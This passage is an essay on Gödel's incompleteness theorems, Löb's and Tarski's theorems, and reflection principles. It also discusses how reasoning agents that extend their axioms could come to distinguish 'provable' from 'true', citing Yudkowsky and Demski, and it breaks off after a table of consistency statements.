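# Provability as a stand-in for truth among agents that extend their axioms

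## Proof and truth in first-order arithmetic

A sentence of arithmetic is provable if it follows from a given list of axioms by the rules of logic, and true if the numbers are as it describes them. In the 1920s it still seemed possible that a good list of axioms would prove exactly the true sentences. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no list a program could write out does this. Alfred Tarski added in 1933 that the language of arithmetic has no formula for "true", although it has one for "provable from these axioms". An agent that reasons only in that language can therefore describe its own proofs but cannot define the truth of its own sentences. Whether such an agent, perhaps one that adds to its axioms as it learns, could use "provable" in place of "true" depends on where the two notions differ. A handful of theorems with fairly short proofs establish where they do.

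### Theories, proofs and models

First-order logic is the ordinary logic of "not", "and", "or", "if … then", "equals", "for every x" and "there is an x", where x ranges over individual things, not sets or properties of them. The language of arithmetic adds 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", and signs for plus and times. SS0 names the number 2, and logicians call such names numerals.

A proof is a finite list of sentences. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as modus ponens (from A and "if A then B", infer B), and the last line is the sentence proved. A theory, or formal system, is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything provable from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms are that 0 is not the successor of any number, that different numbers have different successors, and that addition and multiplication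 follow their usual step-by-step rules (x + 0 = x, x + Sy = S(x + y), and similarly for multiplication). PA also has an induction axiom for every formula A(x): if A holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then A holds of every number. There are infinitely many induction axioms, but a program can check whether any given sentence is one of them.

Without induction, the axioms are much weaker. *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* (Heck 2022) shows this with a structure made of the ordinary numbers and one extra object, Augustus Caesar. Caesar is his own successor, and Caesar plus anything is Caesar. Caesar times 0 is 0, and Caesar times anything else is Caesar. All the axioms other than induction hold in this structure, but "no number is its own successor" is false in it. Since proofs never lead from truths to a falsehood, those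 axioms cannot prove that sentence, although PA can prove it by a two-line induction.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms hold. The intended model of PA, called the standard model, is the ordinary natural numbers, and "true" without qualification means true in this model. PA also has other models, which contain extra elements besides the ordinary natural numbers. "Truth" could therefore mean either truth in every model of the axioms or truth in the standard model.

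The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* gives the completeness theorem as the main theorem of Gödel's 1929 dissertation. The theorem states that a theory proves a sentence if and only if the sentence is true in every model of the theory. So if a theory leaves a true sentence unproved, the sentence must be false in some model other than the standard one.

A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, and consistent if it proves no contradiction. Sound theories are consistent, but the converse fails. For example, adding "something is its own successor" to the induction-free axioms gives a theory that is consistent, because the structure with Caesar is a model of it, but unsound, because no ordinary number is its own successor.

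### Sentences and proofs as numbers

Gödel applied arithmetic to its own proofs by giving every string of symbols a number. In the textbook chapter *Incompleteness*, 0 has the code 1, the successor sign 2, plus 3, times 4, the equals sign 5, and so on. The sentence 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, and these codes are used as the exponents of the first three primes, giving 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Factorising 2430 recovers the sentence. A proof is a sequence of sentences, so it can be numbered in the same way, with the codes of its lines as exponents. The resulting numbers are very large, but the method doesn't require writing them out.

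A program can decide whether a number p codes a proof, in some theory T, of the sentence coded by a number x. It factorises p to recover the lines of the proof, checks that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and compares the last line with the sentence coded by x. (This requires axioms that a program can recognise and not merely list, but any listable set of axioms has an equivalent set that a program can recognise.) Every relation that a program can decide has an arithmetical formula that holds of exactly the numbers that stand in that relation. So there is a formula Prf_T(p, x) for this relation, and any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic proves each true instance of it and refutes each false one.

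The provability predicate Prov_T(x) is the formula "there is a p such that Prf_T(p, x)". A program can check whether a given p is a proof of x in finitely many steps. To search for a proof, it can try p = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This search stops if x has a proof and otherwise runs forever.

Let 'A', in quotation marks inside a formula, stand for the numeral of A's code, and let ¬, → and ↔ abbreviate "not", "if … then" and "if and only if". Prov_T('A') is then an arithmetical sentence, true if and only if T proves A. For PA and its extensions this predicate satisfies three derivability conditions:

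- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves Prov_T('A').
- **D2.** T proves that if Prov_T('A → B') and Prov_T('A'), then Prov_T('B').
- **D3.** T proves Prov_T('A') → Prov_T('Prov_T('A')').

Martin Löb stated conditions D1–D3 in 1955, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* presents them as a modification of a more complicated set that Hilbert and Bernays had used in 1939. D1 holds because checking a particular proof is a finite computation, which T can reproduce. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B. Proving D3 requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside T. The companion chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that this takes about a dozen pages and, like nearly every other treatment, omits them.

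Conditions D1 to D3 are not enough to define provability. The predicate "x codes a sentence" also satisfies all three, and it applies to every sentence, true or false. So the conditions do not imply that A holds whenever Prov_T('A') does.

The last tool is the diagonal lemma, which states that for every formula F(x) there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ F('D'). An English analogue is the sentence: "yields something unprovable when put after its own quotation" yields something unprovable when put after its own quotation. It describes the result of putting a phrase after its own quotation, and that result is the sentence itself. In arithmetic, let diag be the function that takes the code of a formula B(x) to the code of the sentence B('B'), which applies the formula to its own code. A program can compute diag, so arithmetic can express it. Let B(x) be "F holds of diag(x)" and let D be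 B('B'). Then D holds if and only if F holds of diag('B'), and diag('B') is the code of D. D is usually described as a sentence that attributes F to itself. The proofs use only the equivalence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against relying too heavily on the description, because the lemma doesn't show that D and F('D') have the same meaning.

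### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Apply the lemma to "x is not provable in T". The result is a Gödel sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ ¬Prov_T('G').

Suppose T proves G. By D1, T also proves Prov_T('G'). But T proves ¬Prov_T('G') from G and the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. Then ¬Prov_T('G') is true, and G is true by the equivalence. If T is sound, it does not prove ¬G either, because ¬G is false. So G is true but undecided by T, which is the first incompleteness theorem.

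Gödel's own proof assumed something weaker than soundness in the last step. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser used a slightly different sentence and needed to assume only consistency.

By the completeness theorem, G is false in some model of T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a model contains "infinite" numbers, which come after all the ordinary ones, and that one of them satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of G". This number cannot be decoded into a finite list of lines. But T cannot rule out such numbers, so it cannot prove that G has no proof.

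The theorem shows only that some truths are unprovable in T. Any sentence is provable in a theory that has it as an axiom, so G becomes provable when it is added to T. The new theory then has its own Gödel sentence, and so does every later extension, as long as it stays consistent and a program can still list its axioms. Some sentences that were not constructed to be unprovable are also unprovable in particular theories. For example, Goodstein's theorem, a statement from 1944 that certain sequences of numbers always end at 0, is provable in standard set theory but not in PA.

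The second theorem concerns consistency. Con(T) is the sentence ¬Prov_T('0 = 1'). As Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, describes the proof, it consists essentially in formalising, inside T, the argument that if T is consistent then G. The derivability conditions make this short:

1. T proves G → ¬Prov_T('G'), by the choice of G.
2. By D1 and D2, T proves Prov_T('G') → Prov_T('¬Prov_T('G')').
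3. By D3, T proves Prov_T('G') → Prov_T('Prov_T('G')').
4. A sentence and its negation together yield 0 = 1, so T proves Prov_T('G') → Prov_T('0 = 1').
5. Turned round, this is Con(T) → ¬Prov_T('G'), and hence Con(T) → G.

If T proved Con(T), it would prove G, but a consistent T does not prove G. So no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency.

A consistent theory can prove false statements about what is provable. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), adding ¬Con(PA) to PA produces a consistent theory. This theory proves that 0 = 1 is provable from its own axioms, although no such proof exists. To guarantee that theorems of the form "A is provable" are correct, a theory has to be sound, at least for sentences of this kind.

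### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem limits how far a theory T can establish that what it proves is true. If T proves Prov_T('A') → A, then T already proves A.

The quickest derivation uses the second incompleteness theorem. Heck traces it to Saul Kripke, around 1966. Suppose T proves Prov_T('A') → A and does not prove A. Let U be T with ¬A as an extra axiom. U is consistent, because otherwise T would prove A. U proves ¬A, so it also proves ¬Prov_T('A'). "T does not prove A" is equivalent to "T together with ¬A is consistent", and the argument for this is elementary enough to formalize in T. So U proves Con(U), which contradicts the second theorem. Hence T proves A.

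The theorem also has a direct proof, which closely resembles a well-known paradox. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C equivalent to "if C is provable, then A". By the three conditions, T proves Prov_T('C') → Prov_T('A'). Given the assumption that T proves Prov_T('A') → A, it also proves Prov_T('C') → A. That is equivalent to C, so T proves C. By D1, T then proves Prov_T('C'), and so it proves A. Replacing "provable" with "true" throughout gives Curry's paradox, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses to prove that Santa Claus exists. The step from "A is true" to A is available for every A, so the argument would prove any sentence at all. For provability, the corresponding step has to be assumed as a premise, and the theorem shows that T can prove this premise only when it already proves A.

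Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture holds" only if it proves the conjecture itself, which makes the conditional redundant. A person who trusts PA accepts "if PA proves A, then A" for every sentence A, without looking at what A is, but PA proves this conditional only when it proves A.

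Löb was working on a question Leon Henkin raised in 1952, whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability in T is provable in T. The diagonal lemma gives an H for which T proves H ↔ Prov_T('H'). T therefore proves Prov_T('H') → H, and so, by Löb's theorem, T proves H.

### The liar and Tarski's theorem

Tarski required a definition of truth to yield, for each sentence of the language, an equivalence like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Let T be a theory containing enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma, and suppose its language has a formula W(x) such that T proves W('A') ↔ A for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬W(x), gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ ¬W('L'). By assumption, T also proves W('L') ↔ L, so it proves L ↔ ¬L and is inconsistent. If T is consistent, then, it has no truth predicate for its own language. Another version of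 this theorem, which does not mention proof, is that no arithmetical formula holds of exactly the codes of the true arithmetical sentences.

The Gödel sentence and this formal version of the liar come from the same lemma, applied to different predicates.

| | Gödel sentence G | Liar sentence L |
|---|---|---|
| Informal reading | "I am not provable" | "I am not true" |
| Equivalence | G ↔ ¬Prov_T('G') | L ↔ ¬W('L') |
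| From A to the predicate | Only once T has proved A (D1) | For every A |
| From the predicate to A | Only where T proves A (Löb) | For every A |
| Outcome | G is true and T does not prove it | Contradiction, so W does not exist |

The Gödel sentence G, which is equivalent in T to the statement that G is not provable in T, is not paradoxical, because a sentence can be true without being provable. The liar sentence, which would be equivalent to the statement that it is not true, leads to a contradiction because a sentence holds exactly when it is true. We also cannot deny that G exists. A program can check whether something is a proof in T, so the provability predicate Prov_T can be defined in arithmetic, and the diagonal lemma then gives us G.

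Löb's theorem also shows what separates the columns. Löb's argument works for any predicate that satisfies D1 to D3, as a truth predicate W would. T would also prove W('A') → A for every A, so it would prove every A and be inconsistent. With provability, T can remain consistent because it does not prove the corresponding implication for every A.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel discovered the undefinability of truth before his incompleteness theorems. In 1930 he was trying to prove the consistency of a stronger theory by arithmetical means, found that he needed a notion of arithmetical truth, and ran into the liar paradox. Incompleteness follows directly from undefinability. An arithmetical formula can define the set of provable sentences but not the set of true ones, so the two sets differ. If everything provable is true, then some true sentence is unprovable.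 This argument doesn't identify such a sentence, but G is an example.

Tarski concluded that one has to discuss the truth of sentences in one language, the object language, from within another, the metalanguage. His theorem does not rule out adding a primitive predicate for the truth of the original arithmetical sentences, but the expanded language will lack a truth predicate for its own sentences.

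### Reflection principles and the arithmetical hierarchy

An agent limited to the language of arithmetic cannot state "everything T proves is true", because the language has no truth predicate. Logicians usually express trust in T with a scheme instead, which is an infinite family of axioms with one member for each sentence or formula. They call such schemes reflection principles, and two of them are relevant here.

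- **Local reflection for T** consists of Prov_T('A') → A for each sentence A.
- **Uniform reflection for T** consists, for each formula A(x), of the sentence "for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n)", where the A(n) inside the provability predicate contains the numeral for n.

Local reflection implies Con(T), because T refutes 0 = 1 and the instance for 0 = 1 says that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T proves the instance for a sentence A only if it proves A, so adding the whole scheme to a consistent T gives a stronger system. If T is sound, every instance is true, so the stronger system is also sound.

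Uniform reflection is even stronger than local reflection, because proving each instance of a general statement is weaker than proving the statement itself. For example, the axioms of PA without induction prove 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on for each numeral, but they do not prove "for every x, 0 + x = x". Local reflection similarly handles one sentence at a time. Uniform reflection lets an agent that has established "for every n, T proves A(n)" conclude "for every n, A(n)".

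Logicians measure how far truth lies beyond provability by counting quantifiers. They ignore bounded quantifiers, such as "for every x below 100", because these need only a finite check. A Σ₁ sentence has one or more unbounded "there is" quantifiers in front of a formula that a finite check can settle; a Π₁ sentence has "for every" in their place. Σ₂ sentences begin with "there is" followed by "for every", Π₂ sentences reverse that order, and each further alternation adds a level to this classification, called the arithmetical hierarchy. Prov_T is Σ₁ because it says that there is a proof. Provability and truth agree for Σ₁ sentences: PA proves every true one, because a finite check can verify the numbers that make it true, and if PA is sound it proves no false one. They first diverge among Π₁ sentences, which include Con(T) and G. G is equivalent to the statement that a certain polynomial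 equation has no solution in the natural numbers.

Truth is outside the hierarchy. Each level has a formula, itself at that level, that defines truth for the level's sentences. But each formula has a fixed, finite number of quantifiers, and by Tarski's theorem none defines truth for all levels together. *Incompleteness* concludes that every sound theory whose theorems an arithmetical formula can define is incomplete, whether or not a program can list those theorems. If such a theory contained every truth, the formula would define truth. So any notion of "provable" that an arithmetical formula can define, however many alternating quantifiers it takes, misses some true sentence or includes a false one.

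## How agents could pass from "provable" to "true"

An agent could do a lot of arithmetic before the difference between "provable" and "true" caused it problems. Suppose agents A and B write only in the language of arithmetic. A reasons from PA, and B reasons from PA plus the axiom Con(PA). Both can define provability but not truth. The proposal is that A would start by using "provable" where we say "true", find the word unreliable once its axioms changed, and then form a second notion, either with B or alone.

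Treating what an agent can prove as the theorems of some theory is an idealisation. Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, describes it using a reasoner called Peter, who can prove a sentence if he knows axioms and rules from which it follows in finitely many steps. The sentences Peter can prove are then exactly the theorems of some theory. If that theory is consistent, Peter cannot prove that it is, and the same holds for A and B with their own theories.

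### Four steps

At first, A needs a word like "provable" for bookkeeping. After spending a week proving a lemma P, A can delete the proof and keep a note that P is provable. Another agent that works from PA can send A the same note, which is much shorter than the proof. A may also want to write "every sentence in the archive is provable", or "if a conditional and its antecedent are provable, so is its consequent". These notes concern sentences that A does not write out, so A needs a predicate that applies to their codes, such as Prov_PA.

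A can use the note about P only if it can recover P from it, so in the second step A treats "P is provable" as permission to assert P. This habit could be a rule or an axiom scheme. The rule lets A assert P once it has established Prov_PA('P'). If PA is sound, the rule adds no theorems, because PA proves Prov_PA('P') only when a proof of P exists. The axiom scheme states the habit as a general principle. It is local reflection for PA, which implies Con(PA), so adopting it changes A's axioms.

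Suppose, as the third step, that A adopts Con(PA) on a Tuesday. Con(PA) is then provable from A's axioms, though it was not on Monday. The numbers are the same on both days, so if no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA on Tuesday, none did on Monday. A commenter on *Logical Pinpointing*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on how axioms fix what we mean by "number", makes a similar distinction in a simpler case: a dream or brain disease can change someone's judgement that 2 + 2 = 4, but not the fact itself.

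If A's word "provable" abbreviates the fixed formula Prov_PA, it no longer covers everything A accepts. A could instead let the word mean "provable from my current axioms". The AI researcher Abram Demski sketched such a system in a message to a mailing list. In Demski (2009), *self-referential probability theory*, the system updates its description of its own proofs whenever it gains an axiom or a rule, so the description stays accurate.

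If A updates the meaning of "provable" whenever it adds an axiom, some of its old notes can become wrong. Adding axioms never removes a theorem, so notes that something is provable stay correct, but notes that something is not provable may not. On Monday A can prove Con(PA) → ¬Prov_PA('Con(PA)'), the second incompleteness theorem for PA, and file it as "if PA is consistent, then the consistency of PA is not provable". On Tuesday A has the consistency of PA as an axiom. If it reads the note with Tuesday's sense of "provable", it concludes that the consistency of PA is not provable. But every axiom is trivially provable, so A now accepts a contradiction. To avoid this, A has to specify a theory each time it uses the word, as in "provable from Monday's axioms".

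The fourth step starts when B announces that Con(PA) is provable and A, still using Monday's axioms, replies that it isn't if PA is consistent. The disagreement disappears once each adds "from my axioms". A third agent, C, reasons from PA plus ¬Con(PA), a theory that is unsound but consistent if PA is. B proves Con(PA), C proves its negation, and each correctly reports what follows from its own axioms. But they still disagree about what would happen if a program listed the theorems of PA and stopped if it reached 0 = 1. C expects the program to stop, and B expects it to run forever.

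"Provable from B's axioms" and "provable from C's axioms" don't capture this disagreement, because both agents are right about both. So the agents need a word that doesn't depend on whose axioms are meant, and they start to call sentences "true". If B's theory is sound, the sentences compare as follows:

| Sentence | A proves it | B proves it | C proves it | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
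| Con(PA) | no | yes | no | yes |
| ¬Con(PA) | no | no | yes | no |
| Con(PA + Con(PA)) | no | no | no | yes |

### The case for stopping at "provable"

A could decline the fourth step. Instead of calling a sentence true, it could assert the sentence, and its grounds for asserting an arithmetical sentence are a proof. A could also never have grounds for calling a particular sentence true but unprovable from anything it accepts, because it could add those grounds to its axioms and prove the sentence.

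Gödel's theorems don't refute this position. Franzen (2000), in *true but not provable*, stresses that calling Con(T) true but not provable in T assumes nothing about whether Con(T) is provable in another sense. B, for example, proves Con(PA). Pavlovic and Pavlovic, in *From Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, add that scientists normally extend their theories this way, adding axioms to prove more and more truths and approaching completeness without reaching it.

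Some readers go further in the comments on *Second-Order Logic*, another of Yudkowsky's essays. One writes that we can touch proof systems but not models. Another infers that human mathematicians use talk of what formal sentences mean as an informal aid, and that an intelligence could design things and make decisions without it. Wolfram Science's *The Notion of Truth* similarly recasts the assumption that every statement is true or false as a question about what we can determine from a particular axiom system.

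For some theories, an agent can use "provable" in place of "true" without losing accuracy. One example is arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, which Mojżesz Presburger studied in 1929. Its language can express "every number is even or odd" but not "x is prime". Presburger showed that the usual axioms for successor and addition, with induction for the formulas of this language, prove or refute every sentence in it. The theory is also sound, so its provable sentences are exactly the true ones. If "P or Q" is provable, then at least one of P and Q is provable, and if P is not provable, ¬P is. An agent can find out whether P or ¬P is provable by searching for proofs of both in parallel, since one search must succeed.

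But an agent that reasons in Presburger arithmetic cannot define "provable" in its own language. Formulas in this language define only sets of numbers that eventually settle into a repeating pattern, like the even numbers. The codes of the theorems do not form such a set. If they did, deciding whether a sentence is a theorem would be quick, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that the time this takes grows, in the worst case, doubly exponentially with the sentence's length.

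Other complete and sound theories have the same limitation. If such a theory had both enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma and a formula for its own provability, that formula would define truth, because the theory's provable sentences would be exactly the true ones. Tarski's theorem rules this out.

If PA is sound, A could also make "provable" and "true" agree by keeping PA and asserting only Σ₁ sentences, such as "this program halts". A device that reported whether PA proves a given sentence would therefore also reveal which programs halt, as *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* explains. No liar sentence arises, because the negation of a Σ₁ sentence, such as "this program never halts", is generally not Σ₁.

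*Provable Truths* (2009) describes a reasoner with roughly these limits. It can conclude that a number with some property exists by finding one, and reject a general claim by finding a counterexample, but it can never affirm a general claim. Even "for all x, x = x" requires a metalanguage with more information about equality. This would severely restrict A, since PA is useful mostly for its general laws.

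### Where "provable" stops behaving like "true"

If A keeps the whole language of PA, provability no longer follows the rules for "or" and "not". Let G be the Gödel sentence for PA. PA proves "G or not G", which is a truth of logic, but it proves neither G nor ¬G. If an "or" statement is true, at least one of its parts is true, so "provable" cannot mean "true" here.

The quantifiers cause similar problems. PA proves that there is an x such that either x = 0 and G, or x = 1 and ¬G, but it doesn't prove this of any particular number. PA also proves of each number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1 from PA, since this takes only a finite check, but it doesn't prove the general statement, Con(PA). Only "and" causes no problem, because a proof of "P and Q" yields proofs of both.

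A might blame its logic. Constructive mathematicians accept "P or Q" only if they can prove one of the two. Heyting arithmetic combines the axioms of PA with constructive logic, and in it a disjunction is provable only if one of its two parts is. Similarly, a "there is" statement is provable only if one of its instances is. "G or not G" is therefore no longer a theorem, but "for every" and "not" still behave as they do in PA.

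The failure with "not" is more dangerous. "P is not true" is equivalent to "¬P is true", but "P is not provable" is not equivalent to "¬P is provable", since PA proves neither G nor ¬G. Suppose B treats every sentence that PA does not prove as false. From Con(PA), B can prove that G is not provable in PA, so it asserts ¬G. But G is equivalent in PA to the statement that G is not provable in PA, so B also asserts G and contradicts itself, even though its axioms are consistent. The same rule would be harmless in Presburger arithmetic, which is complete.

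These failures occur even if A never changes its axioms and never meets B. A accepts "G or not G" by its own logic, so it is natural for A to ask which half holds. Provability cannot be what distinguishes the half that holds, because neither half is provable.

### What an isolated reasoner gains from "true"

In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, Yudkowsky argues that even a reasoner alone would benefit from the concept of truth, though the conversation between A and B may suggest that it is mainly a tool for settling disputes. He begins with an experiment on children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Asked where Sally will look, children under four say the box, where the marble is, and older children say the basket, where Sally believes it is. The younger children have a model of where the marble is but no separate model of where Sally believes it is.

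He then imagines an AI that works alone and speaks only of beliefs and realities, never of truth. Its designers have it say that Jane believes the sky is blue and also that the sky is blue, instead of "Jane believes the sky is blue, and that's true". The AI can handle every particular case without a word for truth. If someone ships its computer to another continent, and it looks out expecting day but sees night, it is surprised but not confused. It works out that it had stored "daytime" when it was night, and corrects the record.

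Yudkowsky answers that the AI still cannot state general lessons about how to form beliefs. One of his examples is that true beliefs are more likely than false ones to make correct predictions, so a reasoner that favours hypotheses that predict correctly should form truer beliefs over time. This lesson covers beliefs the AI has not formed yet, so remarks about the sky can't replace it. The AI needs the general concept of truth to design better ways of thinking, just as someone designing a better chair needs a general idea of sitting.

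His examples concern maps and skies, but the argument applies well to axioms. A policy of adopting only provable axioms is useless to A, because an axiom A can already prove adds nothing, and any axiom becomes provable once A adopts it. Requiring the result to be consistent is better, but would let A adopt C's axiom, ¬Con(PA). A wants to adopt only axioms that have no false consequences. It can state this requirement in arithmetic for any one level of the arithmetical hierarchy, because each level has its own truth formula, but no arithmetical formula covers all levels. For instance, A can require that a new axiom have no false Σ₁ consequences, which excludes ¬Con(PA).

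So an isolated A could reach the fourth step by comparing its past axioms with those it might adopt. To compare them, it needs a standard that belongs to neither set, just as it would in a dispute with B.

### Why an agent would change its axioms

The proposal assumes that agents do extend their axioms. In *Truth and AI* (2012), Demski quotes a claim he had made two years earlier, that most general AI systems would do so because stronger logics allow faster reasoning and shorter expression of some concepts. He thought that a system that could not endorse the change in its original logic would still drift towards stronger methods in the procedures it uses. At worst, it could act on the outside world to modify itself or build a successor. This continued the idea in his 2009 message that a system which learns about itself becomes a different system, and so moves up through Tarski's languages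 without ever finishing. That message outlined a theory but did not specify the rule for updating beliefs or the system's starting probabilities.

A theorem that Gödel stated in 1936 supports the claim about speed. It concerns a series of systems that starts with arithmetic and adds sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. Each step up makes some proofs much shorter. For any computable function f, some sentence provable in both systems has a proof of some length n in the higher system but no proof of length f(n) or less in the lower one.

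Adding a single axiom is enough for this effect. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a short argument in 1971, which goes as follows for A and B when length means the number of symbols:

1. For any sentence P, B has a short proof of "Con(PA) or P", because Con(PA) is one of its axioms. The proof is not much longer than P itself.
2. A can prove "Con(PA) or P" exactly when P follows from PA plus ¬Con(PA).
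3. Suppose that for some computable f, whenever both agents can prove a sentence and B has a proof of n symbols, A has a proof of at most f(n) symbols.
4. A program could then decide whether P follows from PA plus ¬Con(PA). It would compute the bound for "Con(PA) or P" and check the finitely many possible proofs from PA within that bound.
5. No program can decide this, because PA plus ¬Con(PA) is consistent, and no program decides what follows from a consistent extension of PA. So no such f exists.

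A more natural example than "Con(PA) or P" is "no proof of 0 = 1 from PA has fewer than n symbols". B can prove this from Con(PA) in a few steps, for any n. A can also prove it for each n, but Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of A's shortest proof grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. If n is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, A's proof is too long to write down.

This supports Demski's claim that stronger axioms can save an enormous amount of work, but not the idea that agents seeking speed would move towards true axioms. Swapping Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA) in the argument above shows that C also has an advantage over A that no computable function bounds. And an agent that adopted 0 = 1 would have a very short proof of every statement. An agent that adds axioms for speed therefore also needs some way to reject false axioms that shorten proofs, which is the standard that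 A lacked in the previous section.

Demski came to doubt his claim for a different reason. In a thought experiment, he considered an agent that learns and plans with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which the world moves among a finite number of unobserved states. Such a model cannot learn to count or to match nested parentheses. If the agent also had an external memory, a stack where it could store symbols and later retrieve them, it could in principle do both, but Demski thought it would not learn to. The agent acts only if its model predicts a benefit. Storing a symbol helps only later, when the agent retrieves it, and the model cannot represent that. He concluded that reasonable systems may reject obvious-seeming improvements "due to lack of imagination".

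A is better placed than Demski's agent, because it can describe B's theory completely. It can list B's axioms, check B's proofs, and prove that if PA is consistent, then B proves something A does not. But it cannot prove that adopting B's theory won't lead to a contradiction. If PA proved "if PA is consistent, then so is PA + Con(PA)", then B's theory would prove its own consistency. So A would have to accept Con(PA) on other grounds, or drift into using it, as Demski's earlier message suggested.

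It is also unclear how many successively richer languages an agent would go through. *Tarski’s truth sentences and MIRI’s AI*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the self-improving systems studied at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would need richer and richer languages. One commenter expects some growth but no endless series, since humans invent metalanguages without working inside a super-metalanguage. The commenter suggests that brains arrive at exact languages by inexact, probabilistic means. That could explain how a reasoner gets new languages without starting with an infinite supply. But each exact language it arrives at still cannot define its own truth if it contains arithmetic.

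### Whether the story presupposes truth

A doesn't need the concept of truth to say that the numbers stayed the same while its axioms changed. "No number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA" mentions neither A nor Tuesday, so A can assert it without any word for truth. The explanation of where the concept came from is therefore not circular, though it may look that way because it relies on the numbers staying the same.

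The fourth step is harder to defend. A, B and C had a separate word for each set of axioms and wanted one that wasn't tied to any one agent. They could have chosen "provable from the axioms we all share", which for these agents means provable in PA and would exclude Con(PA). They could also have chosen "provable from somebody's axioms", which would include both Con(PA) and its negation. To choose "true" instead, they must already think that B and C cannot both be right about Con(PA), and that idea seems to be a large part of the concept of truth.

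A defender of the story can answer that the agents need only the habit from the second step, moving from a quoted sentence to the sentence itself. B can call a sentence true when it is ready to assert it and false when it is ready to assert its negation, and can do this for C's theorems as well as its own. B already asserts Con(PA), so it calls C's axiom false without needing a theory of truth. "True", used this way, does not simply mean "provable from B's axioms". Let H be the Gödel sentence of B's theory. B asserts "H or not H", so it can say that either H or its negation is true, although neither is provable from its axioms if its theory is sound. This seems a fair account of how agents could acquire the word.

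But the account assumes that the three agents mean the same thing by their sentences. If each agent's axioms alone determine what it means by "number", then B and C are describing different structures and have nothing to disagree about. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Second-Order Logic* raises this worry by imagining a species that cannot think about "all properties" of numbers, only about what first-order axioms imply. Its members may insist that one model of arithmetic is the standard one, but they can't explain what distinguishes it, and one speaker concedes that they might as well talk about the "fleem" numbers.

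The same speaker later considers a physical machine that searches for a contradiction in PA. Someone watching it expects it never to find one, and this expectation seems to be about ordinary, standard time. The other speaker replies that set theory, which is also a first-order theory, gives the same prediction. But one can also build a machine that searches for contradictions in set theory. Predicting that this machine will never find one takes a still more powerful theory, and the same problem then arises for that theory.

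The machine partly connects what A, B and C call "true" to the world. If the search through PA's theorems ever halted, Con(PA) would be false, and all three agents would be reasoning from inconsistent axioms. If it never halts, no observation will refute C, who can always expect it to halt later. For a sentence like "this program halts on every input", no finite number of runs can confirm or refute it, so observation alone cannot determine what the three agents mean when they call it true.

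## Whether "provable in some stronger system" can define truth

B and C disagree about whether Con(PA) is true, so they need a meaning of "true" that doesn't depend on either one's axioms. Perhaps a sentence is true if some stronger system proves it. The truths described so far that PA can't prove all fit this definition. PA + Con(PA) proves both Con(PA) and the Gödel sentence G. Set theory proves Goodstein's theorem, and a commenter on *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* adds that very weak and fairly intuitive extensions of PA are enough.

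The usual objection is that the stronger system also has truths it cannot prove, and proving those takes a still stronger system. How serious this objection is depends on what "some stronger system" means. It could mean any consistent extension, any sound extension, one particular system, the next system after the agent's own, or any system on a fixed schedule of extensions.

### Why a stronger system decides the sentence

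Gödel's 1931 incompleteness paper concerned a system he called P, which covers numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on through every finite level, or "type". In a footnote, discussed in the mailing-list thread *On Gödel's Enigmatic Footnote 48a*, he wrote that the undecidable sentences he had constructed become decidable once suitable higher types are added. For P, adding a type above all the finite ones is enough. He thought the true source of incompleteness was that one can always form higher types.

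Higher types help because they let a theory define truth for the lower ones. *The Liar Paradox Is a Real Problem* (Weaver, 2017) gives the resulting argument that PA is consistent. The axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers and its rules preserve truth, so, by induction on the length of a proof, every theorem is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA does not prove it. A theory that can define "true of the natural numbers" and has enough induction can carry out this argument, so it proves Con(PA) without having it as an axiom.

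### A chain of consistency statements

An agent that can't talk about sets can still take Con(PA) as an axiom, then add the consistency of the resulting theory as another axiom, and keep going. Let T0 be PA, T1 be T0 + Con(T0), T2 be T1 + Con(T1), and so on.

The rest of this section assumes that PA is sound. If so, PA is consistent, and Con(T0) is true. T1 then has only true axioms, so it is sound and therefore consistent, which makes Con(T1) true. The same reasoning applies at every later stage. By the second incompleteness theorem, no stage proves its own consistency, but the next stage has that consistency statement as an axiom.

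| Theory | Con(T0) | Con(T1) | Con(T2) | Goodstein's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | no | no | no | no |
| T1 | yes | no | no | no |
| T2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| T3 | yes | yes | yes | no |

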